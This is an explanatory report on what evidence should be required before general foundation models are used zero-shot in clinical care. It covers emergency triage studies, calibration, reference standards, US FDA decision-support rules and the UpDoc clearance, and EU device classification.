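# Evidence standards before deploying general foundation models zero-shot in clinical settings

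## What zero-shot clinical use is and what has to be shown

Zero-shot clinical use means applying a general AI model to patients with instructions alone, without training it on labelled examples of the task. Medical software has usually been developed more slowly. A developer picks one task, collects labelled cases, trains a model on some of them and tests it on the rest. A hospital that writes a prompt for a general model skips those steps. The question for evidence standards is what should replace them before the output affects anyone's care.

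In *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) tested seven general models on 39,375 past visits to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, without training or adjusting the models. They turned each visit into a short English vignette with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs. Using the same prompt, each model had to return a level on the Emergency Severity Index (a five-step scale on which 1 is the most urgent), a clinic for referral, and a 1 or 0 for whether the patient needed admission.

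On the admission question, Claude Sonnet 4 identified about 75% of the patients whom physicians admitted and cleared about 76% of those they did not. GPT-5 in its Instant mode identified fewer than 25% of the admitted patients. Qwen 3 identified about 79% but cleared only about 57% of those not admitted, so following it would have meant many unnecessary admissions. Each model came with its own trade-off, which the hospital had not chosen.

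### Prompting, fine-tuning and purpose-built devices

All seven are foundation models, which are trained on broad data and can be applied to many tasks. Stanford HAI's *How Foundation Models Can Advance AI in Healthcare* (2022) dates the term to 2021. The models are first trained on a simple task, such as predicting the next word, using huge amounts of unlabelled text or images. The category is loosely defined. Akshay Chaudhari, a radiology researcher at Stanford, told Healthcare Dive that in practice "everything can really be defined as a foundation model".

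Few-shot prompting adds a handful of solved cases to the instructions, such as five triage notes with their correct levels. This can improve the model's answers without changing its weights (the numbers set during training). *Clinical artificial intelligence applications of vision-language foundation models* (Thirunavukarasu, Li and colleagues, 2026) discusses this effect as in-context learning. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on labelled cases. Full fine-tuning updates every weight, while LoRA, which takes less computation, trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

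*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (Zhang, Guo and Gong, 2026) compared these options on one set of triage cases. Qwen3-4B, small enough to run on a hospital's own server, gave the exact triage level in 48% of cases zero-shot and 66% after LoRA training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a commercial model used zero-shot, reached 63%, and it had the highest score, 82.5%, when answers one level too urgent were also accepted. But the test set included 33 patients at level 1, who need immediate lifesaving treatment, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated all 33 as less urgent, placing 30 at level 2 and three at level 3. A fine-tuned Mistral-7B also did poorly, identifying eight of the 33, though the sample is small. The prompt defined level 1, but it probably could not convey how the nurses at that hospital apply the definition.

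A purpose-built device is narrower still. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*, a multisite economic evaluation in the United States, describes a tool that its makers train separately for each site. The tool predicts three outcomes (critical care, emergency surgery and hospital admission) and uses set cut-offs to convert the probabilities into a recommended triage level. It has one intended use, meaning the medical purpose for which its maker offers it, and device law in the United States and Europe depends largely on intended use. A general model, by contrast, can move from triage to drafting letters within one conversation.

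### How studies score a model

Suppose 1,000 patients arrive and 100 of them need admission. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. If it flags 75 of the 100, its sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model clears. If it clears 684 of the other 900, its specificity is 76%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Here the model flags 291 patients and 75 of them need admission, so the value is 26%. It falls as the condition becomes rarer. Calibration is how closely the model's stated probabilities match how often the event happens. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a 10% risk each, about 20 of them should have the event.

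Each of these figures depends on a reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer. If two senior doctors review 500 triage notes and agree on a level for each, those 500 levels are the reference standard. Weak reference standards are common. In Thessaloniki, the standard was the level assigned by the physician on duty, with no follow-up, so the scores measure agreement with physicians, not whether patients turned out to be seriously ill. Zhang and colleagues had no specialist referrals in their data, so they used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate the "correct" specialties from the final diagnoses, then scored that same model and the others against them. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues point out that many studies of AI advice define no reference standard.

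### What goes missing without task-specific training

Besides training a model, developers can use the labelled cases in a development dataset to see where the model makes errors and to choose a decision threshold, the score above which the software raises a flag. A general model that answers 1 or 0 has an implicit threshold that nobody chose. Rewording the prompt may shift this threshold, and developers need labelled cases to measure the shift.

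Models that return probabilities give deployers more choice over when to rely on an answer. Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage category. With a 5% error margin, the best could decide for or against an emergency for about half of users, and the rest would need further questions. Setting such a margin also requires cases with known answers.

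A model can rank patients well by risk and still give very inaccurate probabilities. In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) used a model of the same name to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital. The model is a version of the general model Qwen3.5-9B, tuned to return probabilities and adapted on hospital notes, but not trained on the outcomes it had to predict. It ranked patients very well, with an AUROC of 0.926 (the chance that a patient who died had received a higher score than one who survived). But its average predicted risk was 31.2%, while only 2.6% of the patients died. The unmodified Qwen3.5-9B was further off. A hospital that triggered an alert at 20% risk would have sent its staff more alerts than they could handle.

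Fifty labelled local cases repaired part of this loss, reducing the average calibration error from 29 percentage points to about three. But at that death rate, fifty admissions include only one or two deaths, so a cautious hospital would collect more cases.

Knowledge of the training data and control over the model version are harder to recover. The developer of a purpose-built model can say whose records it was trained on, but a hospital cannot find this out for most commercial general models. It therefore cannot check whether the training data included patients like its own, or rule out that it included published test cases. The hospital also often does not control which version it is using. Thirunavukarasu and colleagues warn that anyone who builds on an outside model is exposed to unannounced changes or discontinuation, and they see open models as a way to reduce that risk. Researchers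 also have trouble keeping up with new versions. The Thessaloniki paper appeared in February 2026 with results for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and by September other researchers were publishing triage results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6.

### The model and the configured system

Patients and clinicians always encounter a model as part of a configured system that includes its prompt, retrieved documents, filters, settings and user interface. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one such system at a European university hospital. The model, Qwen3-235B, runs on the hospital's own machines inside its record system, and a retrieval step supplies it with the patient's data, internal and regional clinical documents and medical literature. A published score for Qwen3-235B doesn't reflect any of this setup. If the retrieval step fetches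 an outdated protocol, even a model with excellent medical knowledge can give the wrong advice.

The Thessaloniki study shows how much the surrounding parts matter. GPT-5 agreed with physicians on the referral clinic far more often in its Thinking mode than in its Instant mode (a kappa of 0.42 against 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although a user might regard both as the same product. Between 2.1% and 9.6% of each model's answers were unusable, for instance because they named a nonexistent clinic. Nedos and colleagues excluded these cases from the scoring, but a working department would still have to deal with those patients. A real system therefore needs a rule for handling unusable answers, and tests of the system have to include that rule.

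### Six claims and the studies that test them

Saying that a model "works" in medicine can mean at least six things, and each calls for its own kind of study.

| Claim | Study that tests it |
|---|---|
| The model knows the medicine | Benchmark: a fixed, reusable set of test cases with a scoring rule, such as exam questions |
| The configured system does the task on real inputs | Evaluation on real cases, in the form in which they will reach the system |
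| It does so on this site's patients | Local validation on the site's own data, including a silent trial, in which the system runs on live patients while its outputs stay hidden from those giving care |
| People using it decide better | User study that compares people with and without the system |
| Patients fare better | Prospective trial with clinical outcomes, randomised where possible |
| All this stays true over time | Monitoring, and repeat testing after changes |

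Most published evidence falls in the top row. A *JAMA* review cited by Stanford HAI found that only 5% of evaluations of language models in health care used real patient data. A model that fails exams is a poor candidate for anything harder, but according to Thirunavukarasu and colleagues, nobody has shown that exam results predict usefulness in practice. For example, MedJev's confidence was well calibrated on exam questions, with an error of three to six percentage points, but the same model overstated the risk of death twelvefold. Unlike a patient record, an exam question contains the relevant facts and has one right option.

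Tests on real records can also mislead if the records are tidier than what the system will receive. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on triage cases in two forms. On finished records, Claude Opus 4.6 reached a weighted kappa of 0.70 with the reference levels. In the other form, the model received a nurse–patient conversation in stages and could commit to a level or wait for more information at each stage. On a sample of 50 conversations, its agreement was 0.22, while three expert clinicians reached 0.89 or more.

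The researchers then deleted parts of the conversations to find out why. Removing the first four utterances, which covered the patient's main complaint, changed the models' performance, but removing later turns made almost no difference, so the models made little use of what the nurse drew out afterwards. A language model had written these conversations, which is a reason for caution, but 50 others written by emergency clinicians gave a similar pattern. Switching on the models' reasoning modes did not fix the problem. A finished triage record is the product of a nurse's questioning, so a model can score well on it without doing that questioning, which is the hardest part of the job.

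Some systems do pass tests on realistic inputs. Bruce (2026) reports in *Hospital-run AI rivals cloud models in flagging urgent portal messages* that Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group, tested six models on 1,303 patient-portal messages, and GPT-5 missed none of the 134 urgent ones. That is a strong result for a task close to the one hospitals have in mind. However, zero misses in 134 is still statistically compatible with a true miss rate of about 2%, and it doesn't measure false alarms.

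Whether such a result holds at another hospital depends on the task. Lee and colleagues compared their zero-shot model with XGBoost, a standard method for tabular data, which they trained on up to 1,000 local cases. The zero-shot model predicted death in hospital at least as well as XGBoost, but the locally trained model was clearly better at predicting admission from the emergency department, with an AUROC of 0.809 against 0.745. A likely reason is that severe illness looks much the same everywhere, whereas admission also depends on beds, habits and nearby services. Stanford HAI also distinguished in 2022 between laboratory values, which are fairly stable across hospitals, and care patterns, which are not. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, scored close to zero on referrals to orthopaedics at a hospital in Thessaloniki that has no dedicated orthopaedics department and manages only a few urgent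 cases.

A system that is accurate on local patients may still not change their care, because clinicians decide whether to act on its output. The nurses who use the purpose-built triage tool described above may overrule it, and its accuracy won't help patients if the nurses follow its mistakes and overrule its correct recommendations. Automated readings of heart tracings have long alerted inexperienced clinicians to abnormal traces, but other clinicians have made errors by relying on them too much. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence* (Xi, 2026) summarises a more encouraging study by Taylor and colleagues, in which nurses with an AI triage tool identified patients in need of critical care more accurately, and patients moved through the department faster.

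Even that does not show that patients did better. An earlier flag helps only if earlier treatment changes the course of the illness and somebody is free to give it, and each false alarm takes staff away from another patient. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage and found good ranking of adult patients by risk, with a pooled AUROC of 0.874 across four of them. They concluded that this does not establish better patient outcomes or readiness for routine use. Their estimate of 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits, with 45 to 120 extra false alarms, comes from a scenario model, not from observed patients. Trials could settle whether patients benefit, but Thirunavukarasu and colleagues judge that past trials of medical AI have often been small, confined to one hospital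 and built around surrogate outcomes. They accept that tools meant only to save clinicians time may not need a formal trial.

A trial result can also go out of date, because the supplier may replace the model, the hospital may edit the prompt or the document store, and the mix of patients shifts. User complaints are a poor way to detect this. At the European hospital that Yuksel describes, 28 physicians piloted the assistant for a month, and 1,028 people used it over the next five months after it was released to the whole hospital. The volume of feedback was lower than during the pilot, and Yuksel concluded that the hospital needed automated monitoring in addition to user feedback.

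## When United States law requires evidence before use

In the United States, the main legal reason to test a clinical AI system before use is that it counts as a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates. Software is a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, unless an exemption applies. The FDA does not license models themselves, so it may regulate a product that uses a language model to recommend antibiotics, but it does not regulate an email assistant that uses the same model.

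### Intended use

The federal regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR) defines a product's intended use as the "objective intent" of the people legally responsible for its labeling. Their statements, the product's design, and the way they distribute it can all show that intent. A disclaimer therefore helps a company but doesn't settle what the intended use is. If a firm advertised a chatbot to cardiologists for choosing drugs, a statement in its terms of service that the chatbot doesn't give medical advice would probably carry little weight.

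The FDA applied this reasoning to general models in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024), a briefing for its advisers. It wrote that foundation models are typically not made for one product and are generally not intended as devices. Other companies usually build the applications, which may be devices. The FDA also acknowledged that a product that can answer almost any question is hard to classify, because the agency sets requirements according to risk and judges risk from the intended use.

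### The four conditions for exemption

Congress narrowed the definition of a device in December 2016, in the 21st Century Cures Act. Clinical decision support, meaning software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, is exempt if it meets all four of these conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
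2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

A language model that works from typed notes can usually meet the condition on images and signals, but a model that reads scans cannot. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides for a public briefing, counts enhancing an image, measuring it and identifying structures in it as analysis. The slides define a medical image to include any image acquired for a medical purpose, which probably covers a phone photograph of a mole. In one example, the FDA does not intend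 to regulate software that drafts a summary and a suggested diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings. If the same software looked at the scan to produce the findings, it would be a device that the agency oversees.

Text input can fail this condition too. Blood pressure readings from separate clinic visits meet it, but the FDA treats hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings as a "pattern", even when the software takes them from the patient's record. A language model that read overnight charts and warned nurses of deterioration would therefore be a device.

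Notes, discharge summaries, guidelines and published studies all qualify as medical information, but the source of a general model's knowledge can be hard to establish. The FDA regards report-drafting software as a device if it bases a diagnosis on information that nobody can verify as coming from "well-understood and accepted sources". In its 2024 briefing, the agency observed that developers of generative models typically cannot know everything in their training data. A system that retrieves a named guideline and answers from it is in a better position than one that answers from training alone, although the FDA's examples do not settle whether training text counts as a source. The problem is simpler for image models because the agency generally does not treat analysing an image as analysing medical information.

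The condition on professional users excludes any product that advises patients or caregivers. It also allows a product to list possible diagnoses, ranked or not, but not to give a single specific diagnosis or treatment. With a general model, compliance can depend on whether one line of the prompt says "list the possible causes" or "name the diagnosis". The prompt in the Thessaloniki study required single answers, so a product that used it would not meet the condition.

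Whether a clinician can independently review software's recommendations depends partly on time. In the same briefing, the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), officials said they consider how automated the software is and how urgent the decision is. They are concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's suggestion, which grows when a clinician has no time to think. Alarms for sepsis or stroke are therefore devices, as is software that uses a radiologist's report to decide whether a stroke patient should go to a specialist centre. A general model sold for emergency triage would probably be a device too, though the officials added that an acute setting alone does not decide the matter. An image model might meet the independent review condition, since a radiologist can look at the same scan, but it would still not be exempt because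 it analyses the image.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued new guidance on these conditions on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. The four statutory conditions stayed the same, but the agency changed how it interprets them and what it enforces. Industry and the current chairman of the Senate health committee had criticized the agency's previous guidance, from 2022. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), critics argued that the FDA had added limits without a clear basis in the law.

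Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific answer or a risk score for a disease was a device. The FDA now intends not to enforce certain legal requirements (a policy called enforcement discretion) where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other conditions. One of its examples is software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. The agency would still regulate this software if it also used genetic variants with no established relevance. It would also regulate software that predicts an event within the next 24 hours, because the clinician would have too little time to consider the basis for the warning.

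Lawyers interpret this change differently. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) tells clients that software with a single recommendation can now count as "non-device". In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) take the narrower view that such software still fails the statutory test and the FDA is choosing not to regulate it. The FDA's own wording supports their view. The result for developers is the same today, but the FDA can reverse its choice without any action by Congress, and a hospital that has built a service on such a tool should know that.

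It is also unclear who decides that only one option is appropriate. The FDA gives the example of software that usually offers several possible diagnoses but may offer one when the alternatives are "highly improbable". To do this safely, a model must be calibrated well enough to offer one diagnosis only when the alternatives really are improbable. MedJev was not well calibrated when it estimated the risk of death. The maker of a zero-shot product could test for this problem on labelled cases by counting how often the model gave one diagnosis when a panel of doctors would have kept two or three open. But the maker does not have to send the FDA any such test if it stays within the enforcement policy.

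The policy sets no minimum accuracy either. Gonzalez and Newberger generally favour lighter oversight of low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses could endanger patients if not properly validated. They also point out that the FDA took no public comments before making the change. According to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026), the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software the day after it issued the guidance. That document had described how makers could show that their software's output was clinically valid.

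### Reviewing the basis of a model's advice

At the March 2026 briefing, Aneesh Deoras of the FDA's digital health centre said that language models may meet the condition if they "sufficiently enable" a professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently. The FDA does not take "the basis" to mean the computation behind the recommendation. That reading would exclude every language model, because nobody can currently read a large model's weights and explain why it recommended one drug over another.

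The FDA mostly recommends documentation. The maker should state the product's purpose, intended users and required inputs. It should also describe in plain language the general method, the data behind it and the results of clinical validation studies. Each output should include the relevant facts about the patient and note what is unknown. In its 2026 guidance, the FDA accepts a summary of the method and warns against overloading the reader.

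On this reading, a clinician checks the recommendation against facts and sources and can ignore how the model arrived at it. For example, a system might suggest a lower dose of a drug, display yesterday's kidney test, quote the passage in the hospital's guideline that calls for the reduction, and note that the record contains no current weight. A pharmacist can check all of this in a minute or two.

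The method works less well when the model omits something. If it missed an allergy in an old letter, the quoted evidence would still look complete, and the pharmacist would find the allergy only by searching the record again. Asking the model to explain its answer helps little, because the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what produced the answer. Risk scores are even harder to review. A clinician who sees "8% risk of death within a year" has no passage to check and can only look at how accurate such predictions have been for similar patients. The validation results are therefore the real basis for the advice, especially when the company cannot describe the model's training data.

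The FDA asks for little evidence on whether clinicians actually carry out this review. In its guidance, the agency mentions that usability testing may be necessary. Deoras said that the agency has no specific recommendations on what such testing should contain, although it may request the results if it doubts that a product qualifies. Cooley criticises the FDA's own evidence, noting that the agency still supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article published by an aeronautics institute.

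### The 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes

A medical device needs FDA authorization before sale unless the FDA has exempted it from review or chosen not to enforce the requirement. The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk, and the route to authorization depends on the class and on whether a similar device is already on the market.

| Route | When it applies | What the maker has to show | Usual evidence |
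|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | A similar device, called the predicate, is already legally on the market; mostly class II (moderate risk) | "Substantial equivalence": the same intended use, and no new questions of safety or effectiveness from any difference in technology | Comparison with the predicate, plus software, bench and usability tests; clinical data where these leave a question open |
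| De Novo classification | No predicate exists, but the risk is low or moderate | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, given controls that the FDA sets for the new device type | Performance tests and often a clinical study |
| Premarket approval | Class III (highest risk) | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness for that device by itself | Valid scientific evidence, normally including clinical trials |

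Under the 510(k) route, a maker must show that its product is as safe and effective as the predicate, but not that any patient benefits. De Novo classification matters for general models because few older devices have had such a broad purpose. Once the FDA grants a De Novo request, the new device can serve as a predicate, so the evidence in that application tends to influence what later makers supply. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on how it might assess generative AI devices, but for now it reviews them through these existing routes.

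### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc, a California company, makes an app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Because the app advises patients, it cannot use the decision support exemption. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route (K253281) on 23 December 2025, less than three months after receiving the application. The predicate was d-Nav, an older system that also calculates a patient's next insulin dose. The FDA classifies both as drug dose calculators, a product type it places under a regulation for lung-function calculators.

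The clearance letter from the FDA (2025), published with the company's summary, describes how the system works. A clinician uses a web portal to choose the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the glucose target and the rule for adjusting the dose. The patient then uses a keypad, chat or voice to report glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. Cloud software applies the clinician's rule and returns the next dose. By default, it cannot change a dose by more than 20%. If the patient reports a symptom that the treatment plan does not cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

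The dosing is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same dose. The agency also authorized a predetermined change control plan (a list of future changes it has agreed to in advance), and every change under it must keep the dosing deterministic.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company wrote in its own summary that "No clinical testing was performed." The FDA relied on software and cybersecurity testing and on human-factors studies, which check whether people can use a product without dangerous mistakes. The participants were clinicians and adult patients with varying experience of technology and of managing diabetes. The reviewers concluded that users could perform all the critical tasks safely, but did not publish the number of participants or the errors observed.

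This was a reasonable amount of evidence for a calculator that follows a doctor's instructions. Six months later, the company's announcement described something more ambitious (UpDoc, 2026). It called the product the first cleared medical software "that uses patient-facing large language models", and the chief executive spoke of clinicians deploying AI agents to complete tasks autonomously. Neither FDA document mentions a language model, and they refer only to a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)".

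On the day of the announcement, Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA applications, cautioned in *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) that the announcement might concern a newer clearance. The law firm Steptoe (2026) treats the product as the one cleared in December, with a language model handling the conversation and a fixed algorithm setting the dose. Innolitics also found that the public record identifies no foundation model, version, prompt or set of tests for the model. Press reports from 2024 named GPT-4 and Google's MedLM among the models UpDoc used, but they do not establish which models the cleared version uses.

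With this design, the main danger from the language model is that it passes on the wrong facts. Suppose a patient says, "I was 180 after dinner and 110 this morning," and the model records 180 as the morning reading. Because 180 is above the target range of 80 to 130, the dosing rule may call for more insulin even though the true morning reading was in range. The patient could then end up with dangerously low blood sugar even though the arithmetic was correct. Confirmation screens and the limit on dose changes reduce this risk. UpDoc may well have given the FDA tests of this step, since the reviewers described the software testing as comprehensive, but no error rate is public.

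UpDoc also refers to a "landmark clinical trial" that its founders led at Stanford. Healio (2023) reports that the randomised trial ran at four primary care clinics from March 2021 to December 2022. Patients in the AI group received an Amazon Alexa speaker with a custom app that adjusted their insulin using published algorithms. The trial is evidence about adjusting insulin by voice at home, but because it ended before GPT-4 was available, it is not evidence about how reliably a current language model collects the data.

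The clearance shows that the FDA will accept a conversational interface on software and usability evidence when a close predicate exists and a rule set by the clinician controls the treatment. It gives little support to a company whose model would choose the dose itself. Innolitics expects that open-ended diagnosis, autonomous choice of therapy, or triage without fixed escalation rules could need more clinical evidence or a De Novo application. According to Hooper Lundy's *FDA authorizes first Software as a Medical Device incorporating a patient-facing LLM* (2026), the clearance does not set a required pathway for other health products built on language models. Steptoe predicts that later applicants will give the model slightly more control over the decision each time.

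### General chatbots outside medical device law

None of these reviews apply when a doctor pastes a patient's history into a general chatbot and asks for a diagnosis. The chatbot is generally not a medical device if its maker does not offer it for medical use, and the doctor is using the product, not selling it. A dedicated diagnostic product built on the same model could require FDA authorization, even if the doctor asked it the same question. The chatbot may be just as risky for the patient, or riskier, because nobody has configured or tested it for diagnosis.

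Patients' use of chatbots falls into the same regulatory gap. Steptoe notes that the FDA has authorized more than 1,200 AI-enabled devices but none for mental health, while OpenAI has disclosed that over a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide. At the state level, Illinois banned AI-provided therapy in August 2025, and Pennsylvania sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its chatbots posed as licensed psychiatrists. Such measures may punish or prevent some harms, but they do not produce the evidence of accuracy that the FDA can require when it reviews a device.

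Some developers now offer general models specifically for health care. CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare* lists explaining test results to users and triaging patient-portal messages among the product's uses. Statements like these are evidence of intended use, so whether the FDA regulates the product depends on each function. Helping with insurance paperwork is administrative, while deciding which messages are urgent is much closer to the time-critical decisions that the agency oversees.

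The law is less certain for hospitals that build their own tools. In its 2024 briefing, the FDA distinguished the developer of a foundation model from the developer of an application, whose product may be a device. A hospital that writes a triage prompt, connects it to patient records and gives it to every nurse is doing much of an application developer's work, and none of the four conditions depends on whether the author is a company. The hospital would be unwise to assume it is exempt because it bought only a general model. It can ask the FDA for a determination before launch.

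### Duties that fall on the hospital

No federal rule states how accurate a general chatbot must be before a hospital's staff may use it on patients. The hospital still has other legal duties, whether or not the tool is a device. McGuireWoods (2026) lists privacy, data governance, human oversight, state rules on the practice of medicine, and monitoring for safety and efficacy. Before staff send identifiable records to an outside supplier, the federal privacy law HIPAA generally requires a contract that binds the supplier to protect them. Doctors also remain liable for malpractice if they follow a chatbot's bad advice.

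The duty closest to an evidence requirement comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination in federally funded health programs. A 2024 rule applies this prohibition to "patient care decision support tools", as McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* explains. The term covers tools that support clinical decisions, whatever their makers intended. Since May 2025, hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using those tools.

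That task is harder with a language model than with a traditional risk score, which has a list of variables that a hospital can read. A clinical note may mention the patient's age, sex and ethnicity, and the hospital cannot see how the model uses them. But it can take a few hundred triage notes, change only the patient's stated race or sex, and count how often the recommended level changes. The rule does not prescribe this test, but it would be a sensible way to document reasonable efforts.

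In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down the parts of the rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity. The notice in the Federal Register (2026) does not list the provision on decision support tools among those affected, so that provision remains in force.

In July 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ended disparate-impact liability under its Title VI regulations, which cover race, colour and national origin. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice unintentionally harms one group more than another, which is how a biased model would usually cause harm. LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) says the change applies only to Title VI. The Section 1557 duty therefore stands, but HHS seems less likely to pursue a hospital over an unintended racial disparity.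 HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI. They recommend that hospitals set up governance for AI tools, assess risks and bias, monitor quality after launch and report safety events. Following the guidance is not a condition of accreditation. A hospital that follows it still has to choose its own tests and decide what result is good enough.

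## What European device law requires

In the European Union, as in the United States, the evidence that a medical product needs depends on the purpose its maker states for it. The main EU statute, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), has no counterpart to the American exemption for decision support whose basis a clinician can review. If a company configures a general model to suggest diagnoses to doctors, the product is a medical device in the EU, even if it always lists several options and quotes a source for each.

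### The manufacturer's intended purpose

The MDR defines a device's intended purpose by what the manufacturer states on the label, in the instructions for use, in promotional and sales material, and in the clinical evaluation, where the manufacturer assesses its clinical evidence. As in the United States, a disclaimer is little help if the manufacturer promises faster diagnosis in its sales brochure. Unlike the American rule, the EU definition does not mention the product's design or distribution.

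For software, manufacturers generally work from the *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which is made up of representatives of the member states. The guidance is not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the law means.

MDCG counts software as a device if it combines general medical knowledge with one patient's data to recommend a diagnosis or treatment. The risk of harm does not affect whether software is a device, so even a very safe diagnostic aid is one. Simple record search is not a device, but a search that uses language processing can be one if it contributes to a medical purpose. An assistant that searches the record for findings that support a diagnosis is therefore probably a device, while one that only finds last year's discharge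 letter probably is not.

The group also expects the intended purpose to state every medical function unambiguously, and the manufacturer needs clinical evidence for each claim. Without that evidence, the product cannot carry the CE mark it needs to be sold in the EU. A company that offered a general model to "answer clinical questions" would need evidence on children, cancer and poisoning alike. In practice, it has to name particular users, patients and tasks, and find a way to restrict the model to them.

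### Classifying a diagnostic assistant under Rule 11

The MDR sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, with class III the highest. Under Rule 11, software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa by default. It is in class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health or a surgical intervention, and in class III if they could cause death or an irreversible deterioration in health. Software that monitors bodily processes is in class IIa, or in class IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger. All other software is in class I.

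Suppose a company configures a general language model for emergency departments. The stated purpose is to read an adult patient's triage note and blood results and give the doctor a list of up to five possible diagnoses. The classification would go as follows:

1. The product is software with a medical purpose. It turns patient data into an output, and diagnosis is one of the purposes in the MDR's definition of a device.
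2. The output informs diagnostic decisions, so the product starts in class IIa. The part of Rule 11 on monitoring does not apply, because it covers software meant only for monitoring.
3. The company then has to consider what could happen if a doctor acted on a wrong list. If the list left out a heart attack and the doctor sent the patient home, the patient could die. That points to class III.
4. Where several rules apply, the strictest decides. The model would also suggest many harmless conditions, but these do not bring the class down.

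MDCG provides a table, based on an international framework, for classifying software by how important its information is and how serious the patient's condition is. The company could argue for a lower class because a list that a doctor reviews arguably matters less than a verdict. However, MDCG's example of software that analyses images for melanoma is in class III because of its role in diagnosing cancer. Class III looks like the safer reading for an emergency department, where some patients are always at risk of dying. A product that only helped to tell hay fever from a common cold might stay in class IIa. A broader purpose is more likely to include a condition that puts the whole product in class III.

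A device's risk class determines who reviews its evidence before sale. For class IIa and above, the manufacturer needs a review by a notified body, an independent organisation that national authorities designate to assess devices. The class also determines whether the product counts as high-risk under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence.

| MDR class of the software | Who assesses it before sale | Data from a clinical investigation | High-risk under Article 6(1) of the AI Act |
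|---|---|---|---|
| I (most cases) | The manufacturer | Depends on the clinical evaluation | No |
| IIa and IIb | A notified body | Depends on the clinical evaluation | Yes |
| III | A notified body | Required, with limited exceptions | Yes |

### The three parts of clinical evidence

Article 61 of the MDR requires the manufacturer to "specify and justify" the level of clinical evidence its device needs. The law sets no minimum sensitivity or number of patients. MDCG explains the details for software in its *Guidance on Clinical Evaluation (MDR) / Performance Evaluation (IVDR) of Medical Device Software* (MDCG 2020-1). The group accepts that the benefit of software may lie in accurate information, since the patient's final outcome also depends on later tests and treatment. A company selling a diagnostic assistant therefore does not have to show that patients live longer, unless it claims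 that they do.

Valid clinical association means that the software's output has an accepted link to the condition in question. MDCG's example is an app that measures sleep quality and predicts whether a breathing machine will help a patient with sleep apnoea. Published research links sleep quality to general well-being but does not establish that it predicts success with the machine, so the manufacturer has to produce new data.

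The first step is easier for a zero-shot model that names familiar diagnoses, because textbooks and guidelines already link, for example, chest pain and certain blood results to heart attacks. But MDCG expects the manufacturer to assess each clinical feature separately, and a general model can name thousands of conditions. Limiting the output to a fixed list of diagnoses would make the task manageable. A new kind of output, such as a 12% risk of death generated from a set of notes, needs more work. No guideline explains what that figure means, so the manufacturer would have to use patient data to establish the link between the model's output and death.

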